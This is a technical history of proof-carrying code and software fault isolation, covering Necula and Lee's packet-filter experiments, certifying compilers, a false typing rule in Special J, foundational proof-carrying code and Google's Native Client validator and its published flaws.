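4. *M*[r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 ⊕ 8)

The first conjunct is already a clause of the precondition. The second, readable(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8), reduces to another clause, readable(r0), because adding 8 to r0 and then subtracting 8 gives back r0. In wrap-around arithmetic this holds only if r0 was a valid 64-bit value, which is why the precondition contains its odd-looking first clause. The third conjunct is true whatever the tag is. The fourth needs proof only when *M*[r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8] is not zero. By the same arithmetic, *M*[r0] is then not zero either, so the last clause of the precondition gives writable(r0 ⊕ 8).

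Without the branch on line 5, the fourth conjunct would become writable(r0 ⊕ 8), with no assumption about the tag. The precondition does not imply this conjunct, so if the consumer's rules are sound, no proof exists and the kernel would reject the program.

Necula and Lee deliberately made the code awkward. It loads the data and adds 1 before checking whether it may write the result, overwrites the register that held the entry's address, and reaches the tag through a different register. These are normal optimisations on an Alpha, and they made the proof only slightly longer. A consumer that looked for familiar patterns of safe code might well have rejected the program.

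### The safety theorem

The predicate is useful only if its truth rules out unsafe behaviour. Necula and Lee state as a theorem that it does. Suppose a program's safety predicate has a proof under the consumer's rules, and the imaginary machine starts at the first instruction in a state that satisfies the precondition. Then every state the machine reaches either is at a return instruction, with the postcondition true, or has a next state. A failed test would leave the machine with no next state, so no test ever fails.

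In 1997, Necula published a proof for a version of the scheme with loops. It shows that if an instruction's condition holds when the machine reaches it, the machine can execute the instruction, and the next instruction's condition will then hold too. For a load, part of the condition is that the address is readable, so the machine's test of the address succeeds. The rest is the next instruction's condition with the loaded value already filled in, so that condition holds after the load. The other instructions work in much the same way, and the result extends by induction from the first instruction to any later one.

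The theorem does not guarantee that a program finishes; for packet filters, the rule about forward branches ensures that. The theorem also does not protect a kernel that breaks its own precondition, for example by calling the routine with the wrong address in r0.

### Checking a proof by checking its type

The consumer still needs a program to check proofs, and the safety guarantee depends on that program being correct. Necula and Lee used the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), a small typed language that Robert Harper, Furio Honsell and Gordon Plotkin had designed for describing logics, so they didn't have to write a checker specifically for their own logic.

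In LF, every formula *P* has a corresponding type, *pf P*, whose values are the proofs of *P*. Each proof rule becomes a function. For example, the rule for "and" takes values of types *pf P* and *pf R* and returns a value of type *pf (P ∧ R)*. A proof is an expression that combines such functions, and checking it means checking that the expression has the type *pf SP*, where *SP* is the safety predicate. If a dishonest producer passes the "and" rule a proof of the wrong formula, the types do not match and the check fails, just as a compiler rejects a program that passes text to a function expecting a number.

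Assumptions work the same way. The proof of the fourth conjunct above assumes that the tag is not zero. In LF, this part of the proof is a function that takes any proof that the tag is not zero and returns a proof that the data word is writable. The assumption is the function's parameter and has no meaning outside the function, so a producer cannot use it in another part of the proof, where the tag might be zero.

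Necula and Lee's type checker took about five pages of C. They thought it was simple enough that a consumer who distrusted their version could write another. The same checker works for any policy because it reads the logic's rules as data, in a list of typed constants. In a later paper, Necula proved that an LF expression of type *pf P* exists only if *P* has a proof in the original logic. He also restricted LF to a fragment that avoids a step that can take exponential time in the full language.

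The file for the table-entry routine was 340 bytes long, and checking its proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

Necula and Lee call such files "completely tamper-proof", which is true in the sense that tampering cannot get unsafe code past the consumer's check. Suppose an attacker changes the store on line 6 so that it writes 8 bytes further on, over the tag of the next process's entry. The consumer's generator then produces a formula containing writable(r0 ⊕ 16). The enclosed proof does not prove that formula, and no other proof will, because the precondition does not make that address writable. If the attacker alters the proof instead, it either breaks a rule or proves a different formula from the one the consumer computed.

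But if the attacker changes line 4 to add 2 instead of 1, the old proof still passes, because the safety predicate does not include the amount and so stays the same. The altered routine satisfies the policy but puts the wrong number in the user's data. The proof protects the kernel from the program, but the program's author would still need a signature to guard against someone editing it in transit.

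### The packet-filter experiment

The filters had to obey the four-rule policy given earlier. Under the policy's formal precondition, three registers hold the packet's address, the packet's length and the address of 16 bytes of scratch memory. The precondition also guarantees that the packet is at least 64 bytes long, the Ethernet minimum, and does not overlap the scratch memory.

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in Alpha assembly language:

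| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | File size (bytes) | Checking time (ms) | Memory for checking (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
| 3 | IP or address-lookup (ARP) packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |

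In these files the proof was about three times as large as the code. A third of each file was a table of the proof rules it used, and Necula and Lee expected the table's size to matter less in larger programs.

Filter 4 is the most interesting to prove safe, because it must compute where to read. IP headers vary in length, so the filter reads the header byte that gives the length and uses it to find the port number further on in the packet. The sender chooses that byte, and the safety predicate covers every possible state of memory, so the proof has to cover every value a hostile sender could put there. Necula and Lee had also compressed the calculation by hand into a shift, a mask and an addition, and the proof had to justify that compressed code.

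They compared the filters with equivalent ones under three other methods on a 175 MHz Alpha, using 200,000 packets recorded on a busy network at Carnegie Mellon. The first was the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), then the standard method, which interprets filters written in a small special-purpose language. The second was to write filters in the safe part of Modula-3, a type-safe language used for extensions to the experimental operating system SPIN. The third was software fault isolation.

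The proof-carrying filters were the fastest of the four. They were ten times as fast as BPF, about 25 per cent faster than the fault-isolated filters and, according to Necula's 1997 summary, twice as fast as the Modula-3 filters. However, they took longer to start because the kernel had to check the proof first. For Filter 4, the total time including the check fell below that of BPF after 1,200 packets, Modula-3 after 10,500 and fault isolation after 28,000. At about 1,000 packets a second, the network carried 28,000 packets in about half a minute.

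Only part of the speed advantage came from the proofs. The proof-carrying filters were hand-tuned assembly code, while a compiler had produced the Modula-3 ones, and BPF was slow mainly because it interpreted each filter. Necula and Lee note that a kernel could compile such filters instead, but they would take longer to start and the kernel would need to contain a complicated compiler. The proofs did make hand-tuned code acceptable, and they let the filters omit some checks that the Modula-3 compiler had to keep. Modula-3's types could not express that a packet is at least 64 bytes long, so the compiler left in bounds checks that the precondition made unnecessary.

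The comparison with fault isolation is the cleanest because both versions used the same hand-written code, with extra instructions added to one to confine its memory accesses. The comparison also favored fault isolation, because Necula and Lee let the confined filters read anywhere in the 2,048-byte block containing the packet, however short the packet was. The slower method therefore enforced a weaker policy. They also proved the confined filters safe under this weaker policy, and the same five-page checker accepted the proofs. A consumer could therefore use proof-carrying code to confirm that somebody had inserted the confining instructions correctly.

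These measurements show that the method was fast on small programs, but not how well it would resist attack, because the same two people designed the policy, wrote the checker and supplied all the code.

### Loops and typed data

None of the four filters had a loop. Working backwards through one would never end, because the condition at the top depends on the condition at the bottom and vice versa. The producer therefore has to supply an invariant for each loop, and the file includes a table that maps the target of each backward jump to its invariant.

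Necula and Lee tried proof-carrying code on a routine that computes the checksum of an IP header in 39 instructions, eight of them in the loop. The file was 1,610 bytes, and checking it took 3.6 milliseconds. The routine ran twice as fast as the C version in the kernel.

Necula's 1997 paper made invariants part of the generator. Each invariant splits the program, and the code after it becomes a separate piece with the invariant as its precondition. The formula for a simple loop then has two parts. The first is that the invariant holds when the program enters the loop. The second is that if the invariant holds at the start of an iteration, the iteration is safe, and either the invariant holds again at the end or the loop stops with the postcondition true. The consumer doesn't need to trust the producer's invariant, because the first part can't be proved if the invariant is false on entry,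 and the second can't be proved if it is too weak to guarantee safety. Java's verifier likewise checks the stack map in a class file, so the consumer doesn't need to trust that either.

The 1997 paper also moved from memory access to types. Programmers who use Standard ML sometimes write a few routines in C or assembly language, and one careless routine can corrupt data that the rest of the program relies on. Necula's example was an assembly routine that adds up a list whose elements are either integers or pairs of integers. The compiler represents an empty list as zero and any other list as the address of two words, which hold the first element and the rest of the list. Under a proof rule in the policy, if *e* is a list and *e* is not zero, the program may read both words, and the second is again a list.

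The routine begins each round by testing whether the list is empty. That test establishes that *e* is not zero, so the next two loads are safe under the rule. The invariant (the remaining list is a list, and the running total is an integer) then holds again for the next round. Necula's file was 730 bytes long, including 60 bytes of code and 420 bytes of proof, and checking took 1.9 milliseconds.

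This was still a small demonstration. The routine only read data, so Necula gave no rules for building new values. The policy also left out what Standard ML requires when an addition overflows. By 1998, published examples also included policies that limited a program's resource use and its access to particular data.

### Who has to trust the axioms

The packet filters required a lot of reasoning about arithmetic, and the prover sometimes lacked an axiom it needed. When it got stuck, the programmer added one, for example that a number greater than zero is also greater than or equal to zero. The prover kept each new axiom, and eventually it handled most practical filters without the programmer's help.

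A producer can add any axiom to its own prover, true or false, but the consumer's checker accepts only the rules in the consumer's policy. A proof that relies on any other axiom fails unless the producer derives that axiom from those rules. If the consumer adds the axiom to its policy, the axiom becomes part of the trusted computing base, and the kernel's safety depends on its being true. In the experiment, the same people controlled the prover and the policy, so they did not have to negotiate over which axioms to accept.

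A mistake in the policy's rules is easy to make and could let unsafe programs through. Necula and Lee warn that the obvious-looking rule *x* ⊕ *y* ⊖ *y* = *x* holds only when *x* is a valid 64-bit value. If the policy's author forgot that condition, a producer could set *x* to 2⁶⁴ and *y* to 0. The left side would wrap round to 0, so the rule would prove that 0 = 2⁶⁴. In ordinary logic, a false statement like this implies every other statement, including writable(*a*) for every address in the machine. The checker would accept any program that came with such a proof, even though the checker itself was working correctly.

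Necula admitted that he had chosen the arithmetic rules "a bit haphazardly", adding more as he needed them. That was acceptable for experiments, but for something like applets, every consumer would have to adopt the same logic, and someone would have to choose it well. It would also need more rules. According to Necula's later textbook chapter, a policy for a full programming language can easily have hundreds of proof rules, and one for Java's type system had about 150.

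Necula and Lee also considered letting the producer propose the whole policy, including the generator's rules and the axioms. The consumer would accept the proposal only after establishing that it implied some basic notion of safety. This would let strangers agree on new policies without waiting for a standard. But the consumer would have to check a theorem about a logic, such as "all code that is type-safe under these rules is also memory-safe", which is much harder than checking a proof within one. Necula knew of no general way to check such theorems mechanically in LF.

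### Finding the proofs

The largest of the four filters had only 47 instructions, so the experiment could not show how proofs would grow with real programs. They might grow quickly because of the rule for branches. The rule includes the conditions for both routes, so if the routes meet again, the condition for all the code that follows appears twice. Ten such branches in a row can produce 1,024 copies of the final condition. An invariant at each meeting point prevents this duplication, so Necula and Lee suggested using invariants even in code without loops. They had not yet run into the problem, perhaps because people seldom write long chains of conditions by hand.

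The other weak point was that the prover could not generate loop invariants. Necula and Lee considered this the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. Invariants for type safety were easier to find. In the list example, Necula could form the invariant with a simple rule, writing down the type of every register whose value the program would still use.

That rule requires type information, which a compiler has. Necula doubted that proving machine code safe after compilation would ever scale to realistic programs, and thought it better for the compiler to produce the proof as it translated the source. In 1997, Necula and Lee's only such compiler was for a small language of their own.

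## Why proof-carrying code saw little use, 1998 to 2014

By 1998 Necula and Lee had a compiler for a type-safe subset of C. Over the next five years, they and other groups dealt with most of the weaknesses of the packet-filter experiment. Compilers produced the proofs, the proofs shrank to a fraction of the size of the code, and one team got the software and rules that a consumer had to trust down to under 3,000 lines. Even so, no major browser or operating system began to accept programs on the basis of a proof.

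### Compilers that write the proofs

Necula and Lee's *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* describes Touchstone, a 1998 compiler that produced highly optimised machine code for the Alpha. A second program, the certifier, examined this code and produced either a proof that it was type-safe and memory-safe or a counterexample pointing to a possible violation. A compiler bug that broke type safety would therefore show up as a missing proof.

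This worked because the compiler already had the information needed to prove the program safe. Its type checker had accepted the source code, and run-time tests could cover what the types did not. The compiler only had to keep track of this information during translation, and it could then write loop invariants by the rule Necula had used in his 1997 list example. A test before an array access became a branch in the machine code, so the prover could assume that the index was in range on the path that read the array. Necula describes the prover for such a policy as little more than a type checker, except that it must also output a proof.

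Necula and Lee then built Special J, which compiled Java class files to machine code for Intel's x86 processors, with Christopher Colby and others at Cedilla Systems, a company in Pittsburgh. Their system, described in *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java* (Colby, Lee and Necula, 2000), put the proof in an extra section of an ordinary object file, where existing tools would ignore it. A thin layer of C on the receiving machine checked the proof and then discarded it. The team wanted this layer to fit on anything from a desktop computer to a smart card.

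They planned to demonstrate the system by running a small graphics program as Java bytecode (safe but slow), compiled C (fast but unsafe) and certified machine code (fast and safe). They would also tamper with the certified file in various ways to show that the host rejected it. The compiler was unfinished. It handled objects, exceptions and floating-point arithmetic, but not threads or loading new classes at run time, and it could not yet remove unnecessary array-bounds checks. A year later, Necula (2001) reported in *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software* that the system handled Java programs of up to 100,000 lines.

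Special J proved that those programs obeyed Java's typing rules. Colby and colleagues listed limits on running time and memory as future work.

### Sending the checker's choices instead of the proof

A proof in the Edinburgh Logical Framework repeats the same formulas many times. Necula's textbook example is the trivial theorem that *F* implies "*F* and *F*". The theorem contains *F* three times, but its proof contains *F* six times, because every proof rule names the formulas to which it applies. For a chain of *n* copies of *F* joined by "and", the proof can repeat *F* about *n*²/2 times, and the checker has to read and compare all the copies.

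Necula's first remedy was to replace the repeated formulas with placeholders. The checker already has the formula to be proved, so it can fill in the placeholders as it goes by matching each rule against that formula. With this kind of saving, proofs for Special J were 10 to 40 per cent of the size of the code, compared with about 300 per cent for the earlier packet filters.

Necula and Shree Rahul then replaced the proof with a string of bits, called an *oracle string*, and the proof checker with a small theorem prover. The prover works backwards from the formula and, at each step, lists the rules that could produce the current goal. Suppose the goal is to show that an address is readable, and only one rule in the policy has a conclusion of that form. The prover applies that rule without help. If the rule requires the address to point to a word of memory, that becomes the next goal. If four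 rules could establish it, a prover working alone might have to try all four, and then all the possibilities that each one opens up. To avoid this search, the producer supplies two bits that pick the right rule.

The consumer does not have to trust the string, because the prover applies only the policy's own rules. If a bit is wrong, the prover reaches a dead end and rejects the program. Routine proof steps need few bits or none, so the method suits type-safety proofs, which are long but mathematically simple.

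Necula put the oracle strings at 15 per cent of the size of the machine code and less than a tenth of the size of the corresponding proofs, so the proofs must have been more than one and a half times as large as the code. This is hard to reconcile with the figures Colby and colleagues gave in 2000, which were 10 to 40 per cent for proofs and an expected 5 to 10 per cent for oracle strings. The measurements probably used different programs or a different encoding as the baseline. By either set of figures, a proof of type safety now added only modestly to the size of a download.

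### A false rule in Special J

The producer's tools had become more convenient, but the consumer still had to trust the policy's proof rules, and at least one of the rules for Java was wrong.

Every Java object contains a pointer to a table of its class's methods. To run `x.toString()`, compiled code fetches the table from *x*, fetches the address of `toString` from the table, and jumps to it, passing *x* as the argument. Special J's rules also let the code pass another object, *y*, if *x* and *y* had the same declared class. But two objects declared as `Object` can belong to different classes when the program runs.

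Christopher League, who worked on the problem as a doctoral student at Yale with Zhong Shao and Valery Trifonov, showed how to exploit this in his thesis defence, *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure* (2002). In his example, *x* is an object whose first field refers to an array of bytes, and whose `toString` method writes the number 42 into that array. The first field of *y* is an ordinary integer. When the code calls *x*'s method on *y*, the method treats the integer as the address of an array and writes there. The attacker picks the integer, and so influences which part of memory the program overwrites.

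League called this a major security hole and said it had gone undetected for more than three years. An honest compiler never generates such a call, so ordinary use would not have revealed the mistake. The proof checker worked correctly but relied on a false rule, the danger Necula and Lee had warned of in 1996 with their false arithmetic axiom. A false typing rule is harder to spot than a false axiom of arithmetic because it looks like a sensible statement about Java.

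League's own compiler avoided special rules for Java by translating objects into a general type system whose soundness was simpler to prove. In that system, each object has its own hidden type, and a method taken from *x*'s table accepts only an argument with *x*'s hidden type. The type checker was about 1,000 lines long, but it checked an intermediate form of the program, so the consumer still had to trust the code that turned this form into machine instructions.

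### Proving the typing rules

In *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code* (2000), Andrew Appel and Amy Felty had already proposed a design that would have kept the bad rule out. They objected to having any typing rules in the safety policy. Such rules fix how a program lays out its data in memory, so in effect they tie the consumer to one programming language and one compiler. Somebody also has to prove the rules sound, and Necula had done that outside the system, where the consumer's checker could not confirm the proof.

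In *foundational proof-carrying code*, as this approach came to be known, the consumer's axioms cover only logic, arithmetic, the effect of each machine instruction, and which addresses a program may use. The producer defines its own types as statements about memory. For example, "*v* is a pair" can mean four things at once:

- address *v* is readable
- address *v* + 1 is readable
- the word at *v* has the first type
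- the word at *v* + 1 has the second type

Necula's system assumed the rule that a program may read both words of a pair. Here the rule follows directly from the definition, and the producer sends the proof of the rule along with the rest. A producer who wanted to use Special J's false rule would have had to prove it from true axioms, which is impossible.

Programs that build new data take more work, because writing a word produces a new memory state and the proof had established types only for the old one. The write might have damaged an existing pair. Appel and Felty therefore admitted only types that still hold when the program writes to unallocated memory and when the allocated region grows. A program can then fill in a new pair in free space without invalidating what the proof has established about the old ones. They left programs that change existing data, which include most code in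 C or Java, for later work.

Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, tried to find out how small the trusted part could be. Their system checks that a program for the SPARC processor never executes an illegal instruction and never reads or writes outside a given range of addresses. It consists of 2,668 lines:

| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Effect of each SPARC instruction | 1,005 |
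| Encoding of SPARC instructions as numbers | 460 |
| Arithmetic | 160 |
| Logic | 135 |
| Definition of a safe program | 105 |
| Parser for the definitions above | 428 |
| Type checker for proofs | 167 |
| Storage of proofs in memory | 111 |
| Main program, input and output, error messages | 97 |

By the same kind of count, Special J had a trusted base of 36,000 lines, and ordinary Java virtual machines had between 50,000 and 200,000. Edward Felten's figure for the first Java browsers was one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, Special J would contain about twelve such bugs and the foundational checker about one. These estimates are rough, because a line describing a SPARC instruction is not much like a line of browser code.

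Seventy per cent of the lines are definitions. Appel and colleagues stress that the definitions need as much care as the program that reads them, since a perfect checker is no use if it checks the wrong theorem. They also chose not to use oracle strings or placeholders, which make proofs smaller by giving the checker more to do. This kept the checker simple but made the proofs larger, so a consumer could not have both the smallest proofs and the smallest trusted base.

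The foundational approach also required the producer to prove much more. The Princeton group eventually built a complete prototype, with a compiler from the core of Standard ML to SPARC code and a nearly complete machine-checked proof that its typing rules were sound. Five years after Appel and Felty's paper, Wu was still working out how to connect the pieces in *Interfacing Compilers, Proof Checkers, and Proofs for Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2005).

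### Sending types or analysis results

Other researchers thought a general logic was more than most consumers needed. In 1998 Greg Morrisett, David Walker, Karl Crary and Neal Glew introduced *typed assembly language*, in which the producer sends machine code with type annotations. A label at the top of a loop might be annotated "register 1 holds a list of integers and register 2 holds an integer". The checker assumes those types when it reads the code after the label, and at every jump to the label it confirms that the registers hold values of those types. Java's stack maps do the same job for bytecode.

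Typed assembly language uses compact annotations that a compiler can produce automatically, but the consumer has to accept a fixed type system, whose rules and checker belong to the trusted computing base. Appel and Felty point out that proof-carrying code can combine types with other reasoning about how values move through a program, which typed assembly language could not do.

*Abstraction-carrying code*, which Elvira Albert, Germán Puebla and Manuel Hermenegildo proposed in 2004, replaces the proof with the result of a program analysis. Suppose a loop starts with *i* = 0 and, while *i* is less than 8, reads element *i* of an eight-element array and adds 1 to *i*. An analyser that tracks ranges might need several passes over the loop to find that *i* is always between 0 and 8 at the test. The producer sends that range, and the consumer checks it in one pass. If *i* is between 0 and 8 and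 passes the test, it is between 0 and 7, so the read is safe. Adding 1 gives a value between 1 and 8, which is still inside the range. If the producer had sent the range 0 to 5, adding 1 would have given 1 to 6, and the consumer would have rejected the program because 6 is outside the range.

This spares the consumer the fixed-point search, but the consumer must trust the rules for how each instruction changes a range. The consumer can also check only properties that the chosen analysis can express.

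### Explanations for the lack of use

Neither alternative became a standard way to distribute programs. Typed assembly language avoided both large proofs and difficult ones, so its limited adoption is evidence against either being the main obstacle. Stack maps did spread, but Sun supplied both the standard Java compiler and the virtual machine, and could change them together.

A better-supported explanation is that certifying compilers offered consumers little they did not already have. Special J guaranteed Java's type safety, but the bytecode verifier already did that. Special J's advantages were speed and a smaller trusted base. The speed advantage was largest over an interpreter, and in 1999 Sun released HotSpot, a virtual machine that compiled the busiest parts of a program to optimised machine code as it ran. HotSpot's compiler added to the code that consumers had to trust, and Appel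 and Felty noted that such compilers can reach a million lines and cannot be free of bugs. But most of the Java exploits that researchers later collected went through the standard library and its permission checks, and a certified program would presumably have called the same library. The overlap with bytecode is clear from the published designs, but it is an inference that potential users turned the technology down because of it.

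Proofs could have been worth producing for policies that bytecode could not express. Necula's example is a policy that lets a program read local files and send data over the network, but not send anything after it has read a file. He adds an imaginary register that records the history of the program's calls, and each call to the sending service needs a proof that the history contains no read. A proof could also show that an interrupt routine finishes within a given number of instructions, a limit that is hard to enforce while the routine is running.

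A compiler can prove type safety because the source language already guarantees it. Few languages guarantee anything about the order of network calls or the number of instructions, so a person usually has to write the proof. Necula concedes this in his textbook chapter, the closest thing to a retrospective by one of the inventors: "the more complex the safety policy the more onerous the burden of proof". Experience with operating systems supports him. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, a post by the blogger microkerneldude, reproduces a table that lists 20 lines of proof per line of code for seL4, a small kernel with a proof of correctness. He presents the table as an example of misleading statistics, and seL4's proof covers far more than any mobile-code policy would. Still, every system in the table needed at least five lines of proof per line of code. The effort of writing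 proofs by hand is the best-supported explanation, at least until AI models began to write proofs in the 2020s. It explains why richer policies stayed rare, but not why nobody adopted the policies that took little effort to prove.

Consumers also had to publish policies before any producer could certify code against them, and the major platforms never did. This may have been a symptom of proof-carrying code's low use rather than a cause. Browser makers had no reason to publish a policy until there were programs that met it, and developers had no reason to certify programs that no browser would check. Writing a policy was also hard. *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and Felten, 2001) treated it as a research problem, since the policy had to be consistent and someone had to establish that the host met its obligations under it. Whenever a consumer changed the proof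 rules, someone had to redo the soundness argument.

Signatures and isolation took less work than proof-carrying code for everyone involved. They needed no proofs, and isolation worked on programs in any language. To enforce even Necula's file-reading policy, the host only has to set a flag when the program reads a file and check it when the program tries to send data over the network. A proof would save only that one check per network call, which takes almost no time. In most programs, few users would notice the slowdown from fault isolation. Both methods spread while proof-carrying code did not, but there is little evidence that the people who chose them had considered proofs. The comparison therefore explains the success of signatures and isolation better than it explains the failure of proof-carrying code.

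Cedilla Systems was the one company that tried to sell proof-carrying code, so its history might have helped explain why the technique saw little use. In 2000 Colby and colleagues planned to release their system to the public, but the founders do not appear to have published an account of what happened next. The company may have run out of money, failed to find customers or moved on to something else, so what is known about it does not show that the market rejected proof-carrying code.

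Certifying compilers survived, but no longer as a way to admit untrusted code. *Cogent*, by O'Connor, Chen and colleagues, describes a language whose compiler generates C code together with a proof that the C behaves as the source program specifies. Engineers use the compiler to verify software they are writing themselves.

Linux developers faced the original problem again in 2014, when they gave the kernel a general way to run small user-supplied programs, including packet filters. They put an analyser in the kernel and required only the program from its producer.

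## Native Client, from 2009 to its withdrawal

Software fault isolation requires only a few added instructions instead of the proof that proof-carrying code requires. Its largest trial on untrusted code was Native Client, which Google released as a research project in December 2008 and enabled in Chrome in 2011. Native Client let web pages run compiled C and C++ programs, such as games, without asking the user's permission.

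### Forcing an address into range

Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993), in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, ran an untrusted module inside a larger program. They gave the module its own region of the program's memory and rewrote its machine code so that it could not write or jump outside that region. Putting the module in a separate process would also have protected the program, but it would have made every call between the module and the program slow.

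The method requires little computation if the region's size is a power of two and its starting address is a multiple of that size. For example, in a 256 MB region that starts at the hexadecimal address 0x20000000, every address begins with the digit 2, and the other seven digits can be anything. Before each write, the added instructions set the first digit of the address to 2. An address already inside the region stays the same. A stray write to 0x76543210, which is outside the region, goes to 0x26543210 instead, where it may corrupt the module's own data but not data outside the region.

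This *masking* does not detect the error. The program carries on with a wrong address, which is acceptable because the consumer only needs the write to stay inside the sandbox. McCamant and Morrisett, in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* (2006), found that testing each address instead, and stopping the program if one was out of range, added a further 12 per cent to the running time of some realistic programs.

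A hostile module could try to jump straight to the write and skip the masking. A checker can inspect a jump's target in advance if the target is fixed, but an indirect jump, such as a return from a function, takes its target from a register at run time. Wahbe and colleagues therefore reserved one register for the addresses of writes. The code had to mask this register immediately after changing it, so the register held an address inside the region at every jump, and the next write was harmless wherever the jump landed. The scheme used five registers in total, which had little effect on the MIPS and Alpha processors they used, because those had 32.

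### Jumping into the middle of an instruction

Most personal computers used Intel's x86 design, which in its 32-bit form has only eight general registers. Its instructions vary in length from one to fifteen bytes and can start at any byte. For example, the five bytes B8 CD 80 00 00 load the number 32,973 into a register, but if the processor starts one byte later, it reads CD 80, which on Linux is a call to the operating system. A checker that read the program only from the beginning would miss that call. To be safe, it would have to examine the code starting at every byte, which McCamant and Morrisett considered infeasible.

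Instead, they restricted where jumps could land. Their tool divided the code into equal-sized blocks and padded them with instructions that do nothing, so that no instruction crossed from one block into the next. Their blocks were 16 bytes long, while Native Client's are 32 and are usually called *bundles*. Before every indirect jump, the program clears the last five bits of the target, which rounds it down to a multiple of 32. For example, the target 0x1234567B becomes 0x12345660, the start of a bundle.

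An indirect jump can then reach only the first instruction of a bundle. If a masking instruction is in the same bundle as the jump or write it protects, no indirect jump can land between them, so the method needs no reserved registers. The tool also placed each call at the end of a bundle so that the function would return to the start of the next. McCamant and Morrisett's version slowed a standard set of test programs by an average of 21 per cent.

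### The validator's rules

*Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) reduced that overhead by using segments, an old and little-used feature of 32-bit x86 processors. The operating system can give a program a segment of memory, and the processor checks every access against the segment's limits. Native Client put each module in a segment of 256 MB, so reads and writes needed no masking. Only indirect jumps still needed a mask, and only to align their targets, because a second segment kept jumps within the code. In a real module, the address 0x12345660 would lie beyond the 256 MB limit, and the processor would have stopped the program.

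The checker, which Google called the validator, enforced seven rules:

1. Nothing can write to the code once it is in memory.
2. The code starts at a fixed address, 64 KB into the module's memory.
3. Every indirect jump or call uses a fixed pair of instructions, one that masks the target and one that jumps.
4. At least one halt instruction follows the code and fills the rest of the last page of memory.
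5. No instruction, and no mask-and-jump pair, crosses a 32-byte boundary.
6. Reading the code from its first byte, one instruction after another, finds every valid instruction.
7. Every jump with a fixed target lands on one of those instructions, and never between a mask and its jump.

The validator also rejected any module that contained a forbidden instruction, such as one that called the operating system or changed a segment. It banned the ordinary return instruction, which takes its target from memory, because another thread of the program could change the target after the check. To return, a function instead had to load the return address into a register, mask it and jump to it.

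Yee and colleagues gave a short proof that under these rules a program can execute only instructions the validator has read. A program can move between instructions in three ways. It can continue to the next instruction, which the validator read next. It can jump to a fixed target, which the validator checked against its list. Or it can make a masked jump, which lands on a multiple of 32, where an instruction must start because none crosses such a boundary.

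The validator had fewer than 600 statements of C and compiled to about 6,000 bytes. It checked 30 MB of code a second, much faster than most people could download it. On the SPEC2000 benchmarks, Native Client slowed programs by about 5 per cent on average and 13 per cent at worst. Most of the slowdown came from the padding, which increased one program's size by more than half. The game Quake ran at the same speed with and without Native Client.

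### The compiler has no say

Google supplied a version of the GCC compiler, with fewer than 1,000 lines changed, that produced code in the required form. But the consumer did not trust this compiler. A producer could use another compiler, write assembly code by hand, or edit the program after compiling it. The validator examined only the bytes that arrived, and a module that broke a rule did not run.

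McCamant and Morrisett describe two earlier tools that relied on the C compiler to keep the stack pointer, the register that marks the program's working area, within the permitted region. They wrote a short C function that repeatedly requested memory it never used, which moved the pointer step by step until it was close to an address of the attacker's choice. The next function call then overwrote that address. The attack didn't require a compiler bug, because the compiler had never guaranteed that the pointer would stay within the region.

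Yee and colleagues present their validator as an application of proof-carrying code. The padding and masks are the producer's evidence that the program stays inside its sandbox. A simple program can check this evidence because it has a fixed form. The drawback is that the policy is as fixed as the one in Java's stack maps. A module that passes can still contain buffer overflows and corrupt its own data.

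### The ways out and the second sandbox

Modules had to do more than compute to be useful, so each could call a *service runtime*, a trusted program in the same process. The runtime placed short routines at addresses that were multiples of 32, near the start of the module's memory. To request a service, a module jumped to one of these routines, which switched off the segment limits and passed the request to the runtime. The runtime offered fewer than 40 services, such as allocating memory and starting threads, and none opened a file on the user's disk or a network connection. For graphics, sound and downloads, a module sent messages to the browser.

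Yee and colleagues called all this the inner sandbox and planned an outer one in case it failed. According to the 2010 journal version of *Native Client*, the outer sandbox limited the whole process's access to the operating system, using ordinary facilities such as access-control lists on Windows and separate user accounts on Linux. In Chrome, the module's process ran under the same restrictions as the processes that draw web pages, so an attacker who broke out of the inner sandbox still had to escape Chrome's sandbox.

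### The contest of 2009 and later flaws

Between February and May 2009, Google offered cash prizes to anyone who could break Native Client. Edward Felten, whose group at Princeton had found many of the early flaws in Java, chaired the judges. More than 600 people entered. Google's *Native Client Security Contest* (2009) reports that they found clever exploits but no fundamental flaw in the design. The winners, Mark Dowd and Ben Hawkes, found twelve of the valid bugs. *Google Native Client* (Rohlf, 2012) puts the total at 20. Chris Rohlf, whose team came second, reviewed the code for Google in 2011.

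The validator had several flaws. Alex Radocea found the first in 2008, before the contest. The validator accepted a call whose target was stored in memory, at an address held in a register. The program had masked the register, but the processor jumped to the unmasked value stored at that address. During the contest, Dowd and Hawkes exploited x86 prefixes, extra bytes that change the meaning of the next instruction. The validator checked for bad prefixes on jumps with one-byte codes but not on those with two-byte codes, so a prefix on a jump of the second kind let the module jump into the runtime.

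Other flaws were in the runtime or at its boundary with the module. One service let a module release parts of its own memory and map new contents in their place, so a module could replace its code after the validator had approved it. Another attack used a processor flag that makes block copies run backwards. Modules were allowed to set the flag, but the runtime did not clear it on entry, so its next block copy overwrote the wrong memory. Hawkes (2009), in *Exploiting Native Client*, classes this as a validator flaw, since the validator could have banned the instruction that sets the flag. It is equally a runtime flaw, since the runtime wrongly assumed the flag was clear.

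The third group was in the browser's side of the interface. In 2009, a web page could run its own code in the browser by causing an integer overflow in the plug-in that handled messages. Google later replaced that interface with a larger one called Pepper, and in three weeks Rohlf found ten vulnerabilities in the code that connected modules to it. In one of them, a module asked for an image of a given width and height. The browser checked that the number of pixels fitted in a signed 32-bit integer, but then multiplied it by four, for the bytes in each pixel, without checking again. An image of 32,768 by 32,769 pixels passes the check and needs just over 4 GB, but the multiplication overflows and the browser allocates only 128 KB.

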